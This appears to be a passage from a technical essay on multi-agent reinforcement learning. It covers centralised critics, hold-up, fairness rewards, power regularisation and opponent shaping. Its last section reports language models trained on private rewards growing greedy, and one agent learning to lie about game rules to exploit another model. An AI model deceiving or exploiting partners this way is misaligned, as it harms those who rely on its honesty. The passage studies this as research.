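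The share-or-take game illustrates this. Under private reward, taking gives the strong agent more than sharing does, whether the weak agent invests (6 against 4) or withholds (2.5 against 2). The weak agent does better by investing as long as the strong agent takes less than two thirds of the time. At the start, the strong agent takes 50 per cent of the time and the weak agent invests 80 per cent of the time, so the strong agent averages 4.45 and the weak agent 2.4. If the fair benchmark is 4 each, this is exploitation. It gets worse for a while because the weak agent is still learning to invest more. Once the strong agent takes more than two thirds of the time, the weak agent starts to withhold, and their rewards move towards 2.5 for the strong agent and 2 for the weak agent. Both are then below the benchmark, which is a failure to coordinate rather than exploitation.

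Under team reward, investing is always better for the team, and sharing is better once the weak agent invests more than a third of the time. The pair therefore moves towards payoffs of 4 each. All of this is true with either critic.

### The best joint outcome stays hidden

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues tested whether a centralised critic helps two agents find an outcome that requires both of them to change. They used the Climb Game, a standard coordination problem in which two agents each pick one of three actions and receive the same reward.

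| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but if agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1 averages about −6.3 from the first action, −7.7 from the second and 3.7 from the third. Both agents learn to prefer the third action, and against a partner that picks it, the first action earns 0. Researchers call this action shadowing, which means that the partner's current behaviour lowers the average value of a good action.

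A centralised critic quickly learns that the best joint action is worth 11. But agent 1 does not control agent 2's action, so its policy update averages the 11 with the −30 and 0 that its own action can also yield. In 50 runs of each method, local and centralised critics both ended at the outcome worth 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found the joint action worth 11.

Restraint by a strong agent can be shadowed in the same way, because it may pay off only if the weak agent responds by investing more. If the weak agent does not yet respond, restraint has a low average value, and a critic that sees both agents will estimate that value accurately.

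A centralised critic does not remove the problem that each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Receiving the partner's action as an input can make the critic's task steadier, because it does not have to infer that action. But the critic's values still depend on how the partner will behave later, and the agent's expected update still shifts whenever the partner's policy does. The common claim that a centralised critic resolves the problem, made in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), therefore needs qualifying.

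### Noise and hidden bias

Two updates can have the same average but different variance. Lyu and colleagues prove that the centralised critic's gradient has at least as much variance as the local critic's when both critics estimate the value of actions. In the share-or-take game, the local critic values every take at 5.3, while the centralised critic values it at 6 or 2.5, depending on the partner. The variance of a single-sample gradient is 4.95 with the local critic and 5.28 with the centralised one.

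The partner's observations add noise too. In one of their examples, two agents each see a random bit and try to guess the other's. They receive 10 if both guess right, −10 if both guess wrong and 0 otherwise. A local critic assigns every guess a value of 0. A centralised critic sees both bits and both guesses, so its values are 10, 0 or −10, with a variance of 50.

This ordering does not apply directly to IPPO and MAPPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two forms of centralised critic, one that estimates the value of a joint action and one that estimates the value of the state alone. Standard MAPPO uses the second form. It subtracts the critic's estimate as a baseline when calculating each advantage, and much of the rest of the advantage comes from sampled rewards.

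With a baseline, extra information can reduce the noise. In the share-or-take game, a local state-value critic subtracts 4.45 from every payoff. A critic that also sees the partner's action, as in MARLlib's version of MAPPO, subtracts 5 when the weak agent invests and 2.25 when it withholds. Because the agents move simultaneously, this baseline cannot favour either of the strong agent's actions, and the expected gradient is still 0.425. The variance falls from 0.325 to about 0.02. (A critic that sees only the game's state would do no better than the local one, because this game has a single state.)

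McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, work out when this happens in general. They study learning agents that must cooperate with partners whose policies are fixed, and they compare critics that see the partners' histories with critics that do not. Both give unbiased advantages. When both use the same return estimates, the wider critic has lower variance if

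$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ measure how much the chosen action's value and the baseline, respectively, vary with the partners' histories, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that value and the baseline. The baseline has to rise and fall with the action's value without varying much more than it does.

In an example from McAlinden and colleagues, two learners and four fixed partners each output 0 or 1 and score a point when all six match. In each episode, the partners lean either towards 0 or towards 1. If the learners play 0 80 per cent of the time, the wider critic cuts the variance of the advantage of playing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. If they play it 20 per cent of the time, the wider critic raises the variance to about 0.26. McAlinden and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the reductions outweigh the increases overall, because the reductions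 tend to occur for the actions that a policy takes most often.

Both methods share some noise. PPO's advantage estimate adds up prediction errors over many steps, and each error depends on which actions the agents happened to sample. Fan and Farina show that this noise remains even when the state-value critic is perfect. This noise matters most in games such as poker, where good play is itself random. They replaced the sampled future actions with averages from a centralised action-value critic. In three medium-sized games, this lowered exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with IPPO and MAPPO. Exploitability is the average amount a player could gain by changing its strategy alone.

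Some centralised critics do change the average update. *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) shows that a critic can bias the gradient if it sees the true state but not the agents' histories. The paper illustrates this with a game in which two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agents can listen for the tiger, at a small cost, or open a door. In the example, both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer.

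The true state is the tiger's position. The critic's value for listening is −18.175 for either position, because it averages over agents that have heard a lot and agents that have heard nothing. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, the correct value for listening once more is 19.93, because they are about to open the right-hand door, which is almost certainly safe. A critic given only the state cannot represent this difference, so it gives the agents no credit for having gathered information.

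The bias disappears if the critic receives the histories as well as the state, as Lyu and colleagues describe for MAPPO's value estimate. It also shrinks when the agents can see nearly everything relevant, as they can in the hold-up game. When the bias does occur, it distorts the critic's estimate of the agent's own return, but it doesn't systematically favour the partner.

### What changes when critics are imperfect

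Defenders of the centralised critic can reasonably reply that real critics are neural networks fitted to limited data, and that the policies they evaluate keep changing. Lyu and colleagues accept this and expect local critics to be the hardest to learn. Xiao and colleagues likewise blame unstable local critics for the poor team policies that independent learners often reach. A centralised critic may therefore have smaller errors in practice, even though a perfect one would offer no advantage.

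The effect of such errors depends partly on $\lambda$, which controls how far PPO relies on the critic's forecasts. In a three-step version of the share-or-take game, if the strong agent takes at the first step, the weak agent invests only 20 per cent of the time in the next two steps, instead of 80 per cent. The strong agent takes half the time in those two steps either way. Taking first gains the strong agent 1.7 immediately but lowers its reward by 1.65 in each later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted return falls by 1.12 overall.

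An exact critic of either kind gives this answer for any $\lambda$. Now suppose the critic has not learned the link between taking and the weak agent's later caution, and makes the same forecast after either action.

| $\lambda$ | Estimated gain from taking first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | −0.92 |
| 1 | −1.12 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the update relies on the critic for everything after the first step, so the strong agent learns to take when it should share. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's predictions of later steps cancel out, so the critic serves only as a baseline and the average update is correct however poor the critic is. The common setting of 0.95 gives the update the right direction here because the drop in reward from taking comes within two steps. With a much longer delay, the direction could depend on whether the critic predicted the drop.

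An early mistake of this kind can have lasting effects. Suppose the strong agent takes so often at first that the weak agent learns to withhold whatever the strong agent does. Taking then provokes no further withholding, and it yields a reward of 2.5, compared with 2 for sharing, so even an exact critic would favour taking. With a better critic early on, the weak agent might have continued to respond conditionally, and the pair might have settled into sharing. The theorem is therefore consistent with MAPPO producing less exploitation than IPPO in a particular game with the same private rewards.

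Theory does not predict, however, that critic errors and noise will favour the fairer outcome. In one test by Lyu and colleagues, a biased state critic helped two agents escape a poor equilibrium that trapped agents with either kind of history critic. In the tiger game, the noisier centralised history critic led agents to stop listening altogether. A more accurate critic can also hurt the weak agent. If the weak agent's caution had lasted only one step, the strong agent would have gained 0.2 overall by taking first, and a more accurate critic would have taught it to take more reliably.

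### What still separates IPPO from MAPPO

An experimenter who finds less exploitation under MAPPO therefore has several possible explanations to check.

| Difference between the two runs | Effect on the strong agent's average update |
|---|---|
| The critic sees both agents' histories | None if both critics are exact |
| The critic sees the state without the histories | Can change it if the policy cannot see the state |
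| One critic is more accurate | Can reverse it when $\lambda$ is below 1 |
| One critic gives noisier advantages | None on a single plain gradient step, but the noise can change where training ends |
| One method trains on team reward | Can reverse it, even with exact critics |

PPO is a partial exception to the noise row because it reuses each batch several times. On the first pass, its gradient is the plain policy gradient. On later passes, clipping drops some samples from the gradient depending on their advantages, so noise can affect the average update as well.

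Urgun and Gungor rescale the advantages of all their agents together. This preserves the direction of each agent's update, but an agent with larger payoffs takes larger steps than it would with separate rescaling. A strong agent could therefore learn to take from a weak one before the weak one learns to respond.

A critic with a single output for both agents does not necessarily protect the weak agent. In the three-step game, the weak agent's caution reduces the strong agent's reward by 1.65 per step but the weak agent's own reward by only 0.3. If the critic predicts the average of the two returns while the strong agent still trains on its private reward, the critic underestimates the strong agent's later loss. At $\lambda = 0$, taking first then appears to gain the strong agent 0.03 instead of losing it 1.12. Team reward would also include the weak agent's immediate loss of 2.4, and that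 loss makes sharing the better choice for the team.

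## The case that the rules and rewards of the game decide

In the three-step game, taking first was a mistake for the strong agent only because the weak agent then invested less. If the weak agent had been unable to respond, the strong agent would have gained 1.7 by taking, without losing anything later, and an accurate critic of either kind would have trained it to take. This suggests that a strong agent, whichever kind of critic it has, learns to exploit when the weak agent can do little about it and the strong agent's reward leaves out the harm.

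If this view is right, changing the weak agent's options or the strong agent's reward, while keeping the training method fixed, will change how much the strong agent learns to exploit the weak one. The argument about options comes mostly from economic and evolutionary theory, which predates multi-agent learning. Experiments with trained agents support the argument about rewards.

### The hold-up problem

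*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the best-known example of hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's dedicated investment. The owner of a printing press installs it for a newspaper publisher, who agrees to pay \$5,500 a day. The press costs \$4,000 a day to finance and \$1,500 a day to run, so the owner breaks even.

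Once the press is in place, a second publisher would pay the owner at most \$3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in only \$1,000. The first publisher can therefore cut its payment to just above \$3,500 without giving the owner a reason to switch. The owner then loses almost \$2,000 a day, and could lose up to \$3,000 if there were no second publisher. The first publisher can do this without a monopoly because the owner has committed to a press that is worth much less to anyone else.

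The press owner can also threaten the newspaper. Because the newspaper has to appear every day, the owner could demand more money by claiming that the machine has broken down. The weaker side is whichever would lose more if they stopped dealing with each other, regardless of size.

A weak agent may not invest at all if it expects the strong agent to take too much of the return. Suppose an investment costs the weak agent 30 and creates 50, but the strong agent can dictate terms afterwards and leave the weak agent only 40 per cent. The weak agent would get back 20 and lose 10, so it declines. The pair forgoes a joint gain of 20, and the strong agent forgoes the 30 it would have collected. The strong agent could promise the weak agent 60 per cent, which would just cover the cost, but it would gain by breaking the promise once the weak agent had invested.

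A better outside option for the weak agent can help both sides. If the weak agent could sell the result elsewhere for $v$, and the two agents split only the remaining value 40 to 60, the weak agent would receive $v + 0.4(50 - v)$. This covers its cost of 30 once $v$ reaches about 17, and the strong agent then earns about 20 instead of nothing. Oliver Williamson developed related arguments in the 1970s, and Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore later built formal models in which ownership matters because it determines what each side can do if bargaining fails.

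Two learning agents would probably discover the problem by trial and error. Early in training, the weak agent sometimes invests because its policy is still close to random. Each time it invests, it loses 10 and the strong agent gains 30, which is exploitation if the fair benchmark is an equal split of the gain. The weak agent then learns to stop investing, and both agents earn nothing. Someone who looked only at the final policies would see a failure to coordinate and could miss the exploitation that caused it.

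Klein and colleagues discuss three remedies, each with a counterpart in multi-agent learning. One party can own both businesses, which resembles team reward. The parties can sign a contract that a court will enforce, which amounts to a rule change. The injured party can also withdraw its future business, which is an exit threat. Without a remedy, Klein and colleagues expect parties to make investments less specific to one partner and to pay for standby facilities and larger inventories that they would not otherwise need.

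Hold-up does not always prevent investment. The example assumes one investment followed by one negotiation, but in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics (2004) let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms. They find that underinvestment need not occur if the parties are patient enough, although some inefficiency can remain. A small change in the order of moves can therefore remove much of the problem without changing the balance of power.

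### When the weak agent can leave

The share-or-take game shows how patience and exit work together. Suppose the strong agent earns 6 a step by taking, but the weak agent leaves after $n$ steps of this and the strong agent earns nothing afterwards. By sharing, the strong agent earns 4 a step for ever. With discount factor $\gamma$, sharing is at least as good as taking when

$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \frac{6\,(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma^n \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

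| Steps before the weak agent leaves | Lowest discount factor at which sharing pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, sharing is worth 400, while taking from a partner that leaves after three steps is worth about 18. The strong agent can learn this from its own rewards, which stop when the partner leaves. A far-sighted independent learner can therefore have reason to share, even with a private reward and a local critic.

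The condition compares only two policies, always taking and always sharing, but the strong agent has others. If the weak agent leaves at the third take, the strong agent can take twice and then share forever, which beats both. If the weak agent's tolerance recovers over time, the strong agent can take again whenever doing so won't make the weak agent leave. The exit threat limits exploitation to what the weak agent will tolerate, so a weak agent that leaves at the first take gets the most protection.

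Leaving also has to benefit the weak agent. It earns 1 a step when the strong agent takes, so it gains by leaving only if it could earn more than 1 a step elsewhere. If its best alternative were 0.5 a step, it would learn to stay. Whether it gains by leaving does not matter if a rule ends the relationship automatically, as in PartnerHoldUp-v0.

The strong agent has less reason to share if it can replace a partner that leaves, as a buyer can when it has many equally good suppliers. If it earns $v$ a step with a new partner after the first one leaves, the condition for sharing becomes $\gamma^n \ge 2/(6-v)$. For a partner that leaves after three steps, a replacement worth 2 a step raises the required discount factor from 0.69 to 0.79. With a replacement worth 4 a step, sharing is not the better choice at any discount factor below 1.

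### Reciprocity between unequal partners

A weak agent that cannot leave may still be able to stop cooperating. In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) study whether this is enough to protect it from exploitation. In their main model, two players meet again with probability $w$ after each round. A player can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a benefit. The high-power player gives $(1+\alpha)b$ and the low-power player gives $(1-\alpha)b$, so $\alpha$ measures the difference in power. The total benefit from mutual cooperation is $2b$ for any $\alpha$.

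Each player follows one of two strategies. It either defects in every round or plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a high-power player that defects collects $(1-\alpha)b$ once and nothing afterwards. If it plays tit-for-tat too, it earns $(1-\alpha)b - c$ in every round, for an expected total of that amount divided by $1-w$. Cooperation is better when

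$$w > \frac{c}{(1-\alpha)\,b}.$$

The probability $w$ plays the same role here as the discount factor in the exit condition. With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, equal partners can sustain cooperation if $w$ is above 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the threshold is 0.8, and at $\alpha = 0.6$ or more no probability is high enough. The high-power player is always the first to find defection worthwhile. The low-power player receives the larger benefit, so its threshold at $\alpha = 0.5$ is only 0.27.

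Meeting this condition does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is also stable at every level of power. The equations of Colnaghi and colleagues imply that, at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $w = 0.9$, tit-for-tat gives high-power players a higher payoff than defection only if more than 44 per cent of low-power players use it. For low-power players, the threshold is 4 per cent of high-power players. The model describes evolving populations, in which the strategy with the higher payoff spreads, but a policy gradient that chooses between the same two strategies would move in the same direction. A pair of independent learners could therefore end in cooperation or in defection under the same rules, depending on where training starts.

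Colnaghi and colleagues also let players swap positions and adjust their strategy to their relative power. In the donation game, such strategies rarely did better than treating everyone alike. But in a snowdrift game, where one player can clear the road alone for the benefit of both, natural selection favoured players who cooperated with equals and superiors but defected against weaker partners, provided repeated meetings were not too likely. A player who did the work while weak could expect weaker partners to do it when that player became strong, but a permanently weak agent would not be compensated in this way.

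In both games, cooperation became less common as the difference in power grew. But this result depends on the kind of power in the model. The powerful player has more to give and less to receive, so it gains least from the relationship. In the hold-up benchmark, the strong agent instead receives the larger share of the joint value, which could give it more reason to protect the relationship. Colnaghi and colleagues caution that different sources of power can have different effects. They cite work on public-goods games by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in which unequal endowments helped cooperation when the benefits of cooperating were also unequal.

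### Rewards that treat unequal agents as equals

The other part of the explanation is what the designer rewards the agents for. One common approach penalises each agent when its rewards differ from those of the others. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show that this can backfire when the agents are unequal.

They start from two existing methods. Inequity aversion keeps a running total of each agent's recent rewards, $e_i$, in which older rewards gradually fade. With two agents, the training reward is

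$$\hat r_i = r_i - \mu\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \nu\max(e_i - e_j,\,0),$$

where $\mu$ is the penalty for being behind and $\nu$ the penalty for being ahead. Social value orientation compares an agent's running total with the average of the others' and, in these experiments, penalises any departure from equality.

The paper illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

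| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First prisoner defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first prisoner cooperates, the second gains 1 by defecting. Inequity aversion with $\mu = 1$ raises this gain to 4 if the round is treated as a single step. When both cooperate, the second prisoner serves 5 years more than the first, so its training reward is $-6 - 5 = -11$. If it defects, the gap shrinks to 2 and its reward is $-5 - 2 = -7$. The gain is larger because hurting the better-off partner also reduces the penalty for inequality.

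Demir and colleagues make three changes.

- *Comparison on each agent's own scale.* Each running total becomes a position between the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far. Both prisoners then score 0.67 when they cooperate, so neither is behind. If the second defects, it scores 1 and the first scores 0, and a penalty for being ahead with $\nu$ above 1 outweighs the gain. The agents' own rewards stay as they were.
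- *Separate weights.* The designer can give an agent with more influence over the game a larger social penalty.
- *Local information.* An agent sees how the agents in its view are doing and receives their latest estimates for the rest, so it does not need constant access to everyone's rewards.

They tested the changes in two games. In *Coins*, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gains a point for each coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. In *Harvest*, ten agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough remain nearby, and an agent can "zap" another out of the game for 25 steps. Some versions rewarded half of the agents three times as much per item as the rest. Others gave some agents a special ability, such as a wider zap.

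All the agents were independent learners that used deep Q-learning instead of a policy gradient. Deep Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the best. In *Coins* with unequal pay, agents on private reward collected both colours indiscriminately. Their average return fell to zero because the high-paid agent earned 1.5 per coin but lost 3 for each of half the coins its partner collected. Inequity aversion helped somewhat. With all three changes, both agents learned to collect only their own colour.

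In *Harvest* with unequal rewards, the original inequity aversion method penalised low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Under the original social value orientation method, both groups zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting the other group to close the gap in rewards. The revised version removed the difference in time out of the game.

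The agent with the apparent advantage did not always earn more. In another version of *Coins*, one agent could take one of its partner's coins to make only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. When both agents trained on private reward, the partner collected most of those extra coins, and the agent with the special ability earned less.

These experiments show that independent learners can learn restraint when the designer changes only their rewards and the information those rewards require. Each comparison used ten training runs and reported confidence intervals, which is better statistical support than the hold-up benchmark's single numbers. But the experiments did not include a centralised critic, so they cannot show whether adding one would help more than changing the rewards. They also tested the three changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

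Demir and colleagues also had to tune the weights by hand. According to the extended version of their paper, under inequity aversion they gave the high-paid agent in *Coins* a weight of 12 and the low-paid agent a weight of 4. When one agent could influence which coins appeared, they gave that agent a weight of 8 and the other 13.5. A designer who adopts the method still has to decide how much each agent should consider the others.

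### Training agents to avoid dependence

Instead of making the strong agent's reward fairer, a designer can train the weak agent to be less exposed. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure an agent's power over its partner by the damage it could do in one step. They take the partner's expected return under the current policies and subtract what it would be if the first agent chose the most harmful action once and then went back to normal:

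$$\text{power of } j \text{ over } i = U_i(s) - \min_{a_j} U_i(s, a_j).$$

Each agent then maximises its task return minus a weight $\kappa$ times its partner's power over it. Li and Dennis prove that every finite game has a set of policies where no agent can improve this trade-off by changing only its own policy.

In the share-or-take game, a weak agent that invests with a sharing partner earns 4, but would earn 3 less if the partner took instead. If it withholds, it earns 2 whatever the partner does. It invests as long as $4 - 3\kappa$ exceeds 2, so $\kappa$ must be below two thirds. Measured power is how much worse an agent's treatment could become, so it can be lowest when the treatment is already as bad as possible. If the strong agent already takes, for example, the weak agent earns 1 by investing, and the strong agent's measured power is zero because it has no worse action available.

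Li and Dennis offer two ways to train agents on this trade-off, both based on PPO. Sample-based power regularisation (SBPR) occasionally replaces the partner's action with a harmful one during training, so that the learner experiences the damage. Power regularisation via intrinsic motivation (PRIM) calculates the partner's power at every step and deducts it from the reward. Calculating that power involves trying an alternative action from the same state, which requires a simulator that the designer can reset.

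They tested both methods in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One agent has tomatoes, the other has onions, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents can use a shared pot in the middle or walk further to private pots. The most productive plan yields nine soups and has one agent use the shared pot and the other a private one. But the second agent passes the shared pot on its way and could spoil the soup with a wrong ingredient. If both agents use only private pots, they make eight soups and avoid this risk. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000.

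| Version | Training | Task reward | Partner's power over agent 1 | Partner's power over agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled soup | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Spoiled soup | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Spoiled soup | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

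With PRIM, the agents earned about 10 per cent less task reward in both versions, but each agent's power over the other fell by about 60 per cent in the first version and almost disappeared in the second. SBPR failed in the second version because harmful actions appeared in only one step in 10,000, too rarely for the agents to learn from them. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the power figures for the failed methods varied very widely between runs.

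The agents in these experiments shared one reward, so neither could gain by hurting the other. Li and Dennis acknowledge that they have not tested agents with conflicting interests, where a strong agent might learn to exploit any remaining dependence. The method also has the drawback Klein and colleagues described. An agent that protects itself by depending less on its partner gives up some of what the two could have produced together.

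### When the designer cannot change the game

Defenders of the centralised critic can fairly say that advice to change the rules or the reward is useless to a designer who controls neither, such as the company with the purchasing agent.

This objection applies to the remedy, though, not the diagnosis. If exploiting suppliers maximises the agent's return, changing the critic because it is the easiest part to change would falsely reassure the company.

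Designers also control more of the game than the objection suggests, including the discount factor, the length of training episodes and the simulated partners. If a supplier leaves after three steps of bad treatment, always taking beats always sharing at $\gamma = 0.6$ but not at $\gamma = 0.9$. In a three-step episode, taking earns 18 and sharing earns 12, and the agent never experiences the supplier's departure. An agent that trains only with suppliers that never leave cannot learn that real suppliers might leave.

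These choices help only if they make the simulation more realistic. If the suppliers cannot leave, an agent trained in a simulation where they could will forgo profits that its owner could have had. The owner could retrain it on real transactions, and the restraint would probably disappear. Protection for the suppliers would then have to come from someone else who can change the rules, such as a marketplace operator, a court that enforces contracts, or suppliers that avoid depending on one buyer.

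The training method still matters when the rules allow more than one stable outcome. In the example from Colnaghi and colleagues, if a method kept the weak agent reciprocating more than 44 per cent of the time early in training, the strong agent could learn to cooperate with the same game and rewards. Neither IPPO nor MAPPO is designed to do this, because each agent's update treats its partner's current policy as fixed.

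## The case that learners must take account of each other's learning

An ordinary policy gradient can account for a weak agent that responds to exploitation by withholding effort later in the same game. But the weak agent may also learn to change its policy for all later games, and the strong agent's update does not account for that change. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "naive learner" for an agent that ignores its partner's learning.

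On this view, agents exploit each other, and often end up worse off themselves, because they are naive learners, which ignore their effect on what other agents learn. They remain naive with a centralised critic, because it can estimate how much the weak agent's investment is worth to the strong agent, but not how taking from the weak agent today will change its next policy. The proposed remedy is opponent shaping, which includes that effect in an agent's update.

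### Adding the partner's next update

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping in 2018 with a method called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A strong agent using LOLA first works out the weak agent's next naive update, a step of size $\alpha$ up the gradient of the weak agent's return:

$$\Delta\theta_W = \alpha\,\frac{\partial J_W}{\partial \theta_W}.$$

It then improves its own return against the updated partner, $J_S(\theta_S, \theta_W + \Delta\theta_W)$. To a first approximation, the gradient is

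$$\frac{\partial J_S}{\partial \theta_S} + \frac{\partial\,\Delta\theta_W}{\partial \theta_S}\cdot\frac{\partial J_S}{\partial \theta_W}.$$

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary policy gradient. The rest is the shaping term, which multiplies the effect of the strong agent's behaviour on the weak agent's update by the value of that update to the strong agent.

In the share-or-take game, let the strong agent take with probability $p$ and the weak agent invest with probability $q$, and let each agent adjust its probability directly. Their average payoffs are

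$$J_S = 2 + 2q + p\,(0.5 + 1.5q), \qquad J_W = 2 + q\,(2 - 3p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the ordinary gradient for taking is 1.7, as before. The weak agent's next update raises $q$ by $\alpha(2 - 3p)$, so each unit increase in $p$ reduces that rise by $3\alpha$. Each unit of $q$ is worth 2.75 to the strong agent, so the shaping term is $-8.25\alpha$. If the weak agent learns slowly, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the total gradient is about 0.9 and the strong agent still learns to take more. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the total is about $-0.8$ and the strong agent learns to take less.

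The strong agent still has a private reward here, and it holds back only because the weak agent is learning fast enough to matter. If its partner never learns, $\alpha$ is zero and the shaping term vanishes.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA needs the partner's parameters and must differentiate through an imagined update. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues avoid both in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Their derivation, applied to a strong agent, is as follows.

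1. Assume that the weak agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_W)$, where $Q_W$ is the return it expects from each action.
2. That return depends on how the strong agent behaves afterwards. The strong agent can therefore make an action more attractive to the weak agent by treating it well later, or less attractive by treating it badly.
3. The strong agent gains if the weak agent repeats actions that turned out well for the strong agent. After good results its update should therefore favour actions that help the weak agent, and after bad results actions that hurt it.

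The mathematics reduces to a change in the advantage:

$$A^*_t = A^S_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^S_k\Big)A^W_t.$$

The sum is over the strong agent's recent advantages, and $A^W_t$ is the weak agent's advantage at the current step. In the PPO version, $A^*_t$ replaces the usual advantage in the clipped objective, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. With more than two agents, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the formula has one such term for each partner.

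In the original choice between sharing and squeezing, with both equally likely, a squeeze has an advantage of 1 for the strong agent and $-1.5$ for the weak one. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, if the strong agent's recent advantages sum to 1, the adjusted advantage of squeezing is $1 - 1.35 = -0.35$, so the update discourages it. If they sum to $-1$, the adjusted advantage is 2.35, and the update encourages squeezing more than ordinary PPO would. The method therefore encourages something like tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues found that their agents learned roughly that strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

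They also tested Advantage Alignment in a bargaining game where two agents bid for items they value differently. Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a partner that always bid high. In Commons Harvest, where seven agents share apple bushes that die if overpicked, the best of ten agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0. No other method scored above 0.94.

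The failure of the agents trained on summed rewards matters for a weak agent because a summed reward restrains only the agents that train on it. If the weak agent alone trains on it, the strong agent can exploit the weak one more easily.

Advantage Alignment has two limitations when power is unequal. First, it needs the partner's advantages during training, and those depend on the partner's rewards. A centralised critic with private returns does not use the partner's rewards, and a company training a purchasing agent may not have its suppliers' profit figures. Second, Duque and colleagues prove that the method's extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which they present as a sign of stability. The proof covers unfair equilibria as well as fair ones, so if training has already settled into an equilibrium in which the strong agent exploits the weak one, the term does not move the agents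 away from it.

### Language models that learn to be greedy

Most work on shaping uses small networks that start with no tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) use three games of ten rounds each to test whether further training removes this tendency from models that already have it.

- *Iterated prisoner's dilemma.* Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. The prompts call the actions A and B and never name the game.
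- *Split No-Comm.* The players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. The players submit claims at the same time, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion.
- *Trust-and-Split.* The players divide ten coins. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. The players exchange one message each before making their claims. The total payoff is highest when the player with the winning hand takes all the coins.

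The trained models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The basic training method, multi-agent GRPO, is a policy gradient method without a critic. The models play a group of games from the same random seed, and GRPO scores each game against the average return of the others.

All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Split No-Comm, they learned to claim every item, including those they valued less. Naive learning on private rewards was enough to produce this greed, and a badly trained local critic cannot be the cause because GRPO has no critic.

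Piche and colleagues then trained a greedy agent in Trust-and-Split against two fixed OpenAI models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and the closed GPT-5 nano. The agent learned to exploit both. Against GPT-5 nano, this began after about 150 training steps, and the gap in rewards then kept growing. The agent sometimes lied about which hand beats which, then claimed the coins, and its partner accepted. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying. The evidence is limited because both partners ran at low reasoning effort, the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run, and much stronger models have since appeared.

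Adding the Advantage Alignment term to GRPO changed the outcome in most runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat and lost only the first round to a constant defector. In the other games too, they mostly cooperated with cooperative partners and stopped cooperating with greedy ones. But of the eight runs per game, one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, and two stayed at the greedy payoff in each of the other games. In the failed runs, the models' language deteriorated until they often broke the required answer format.

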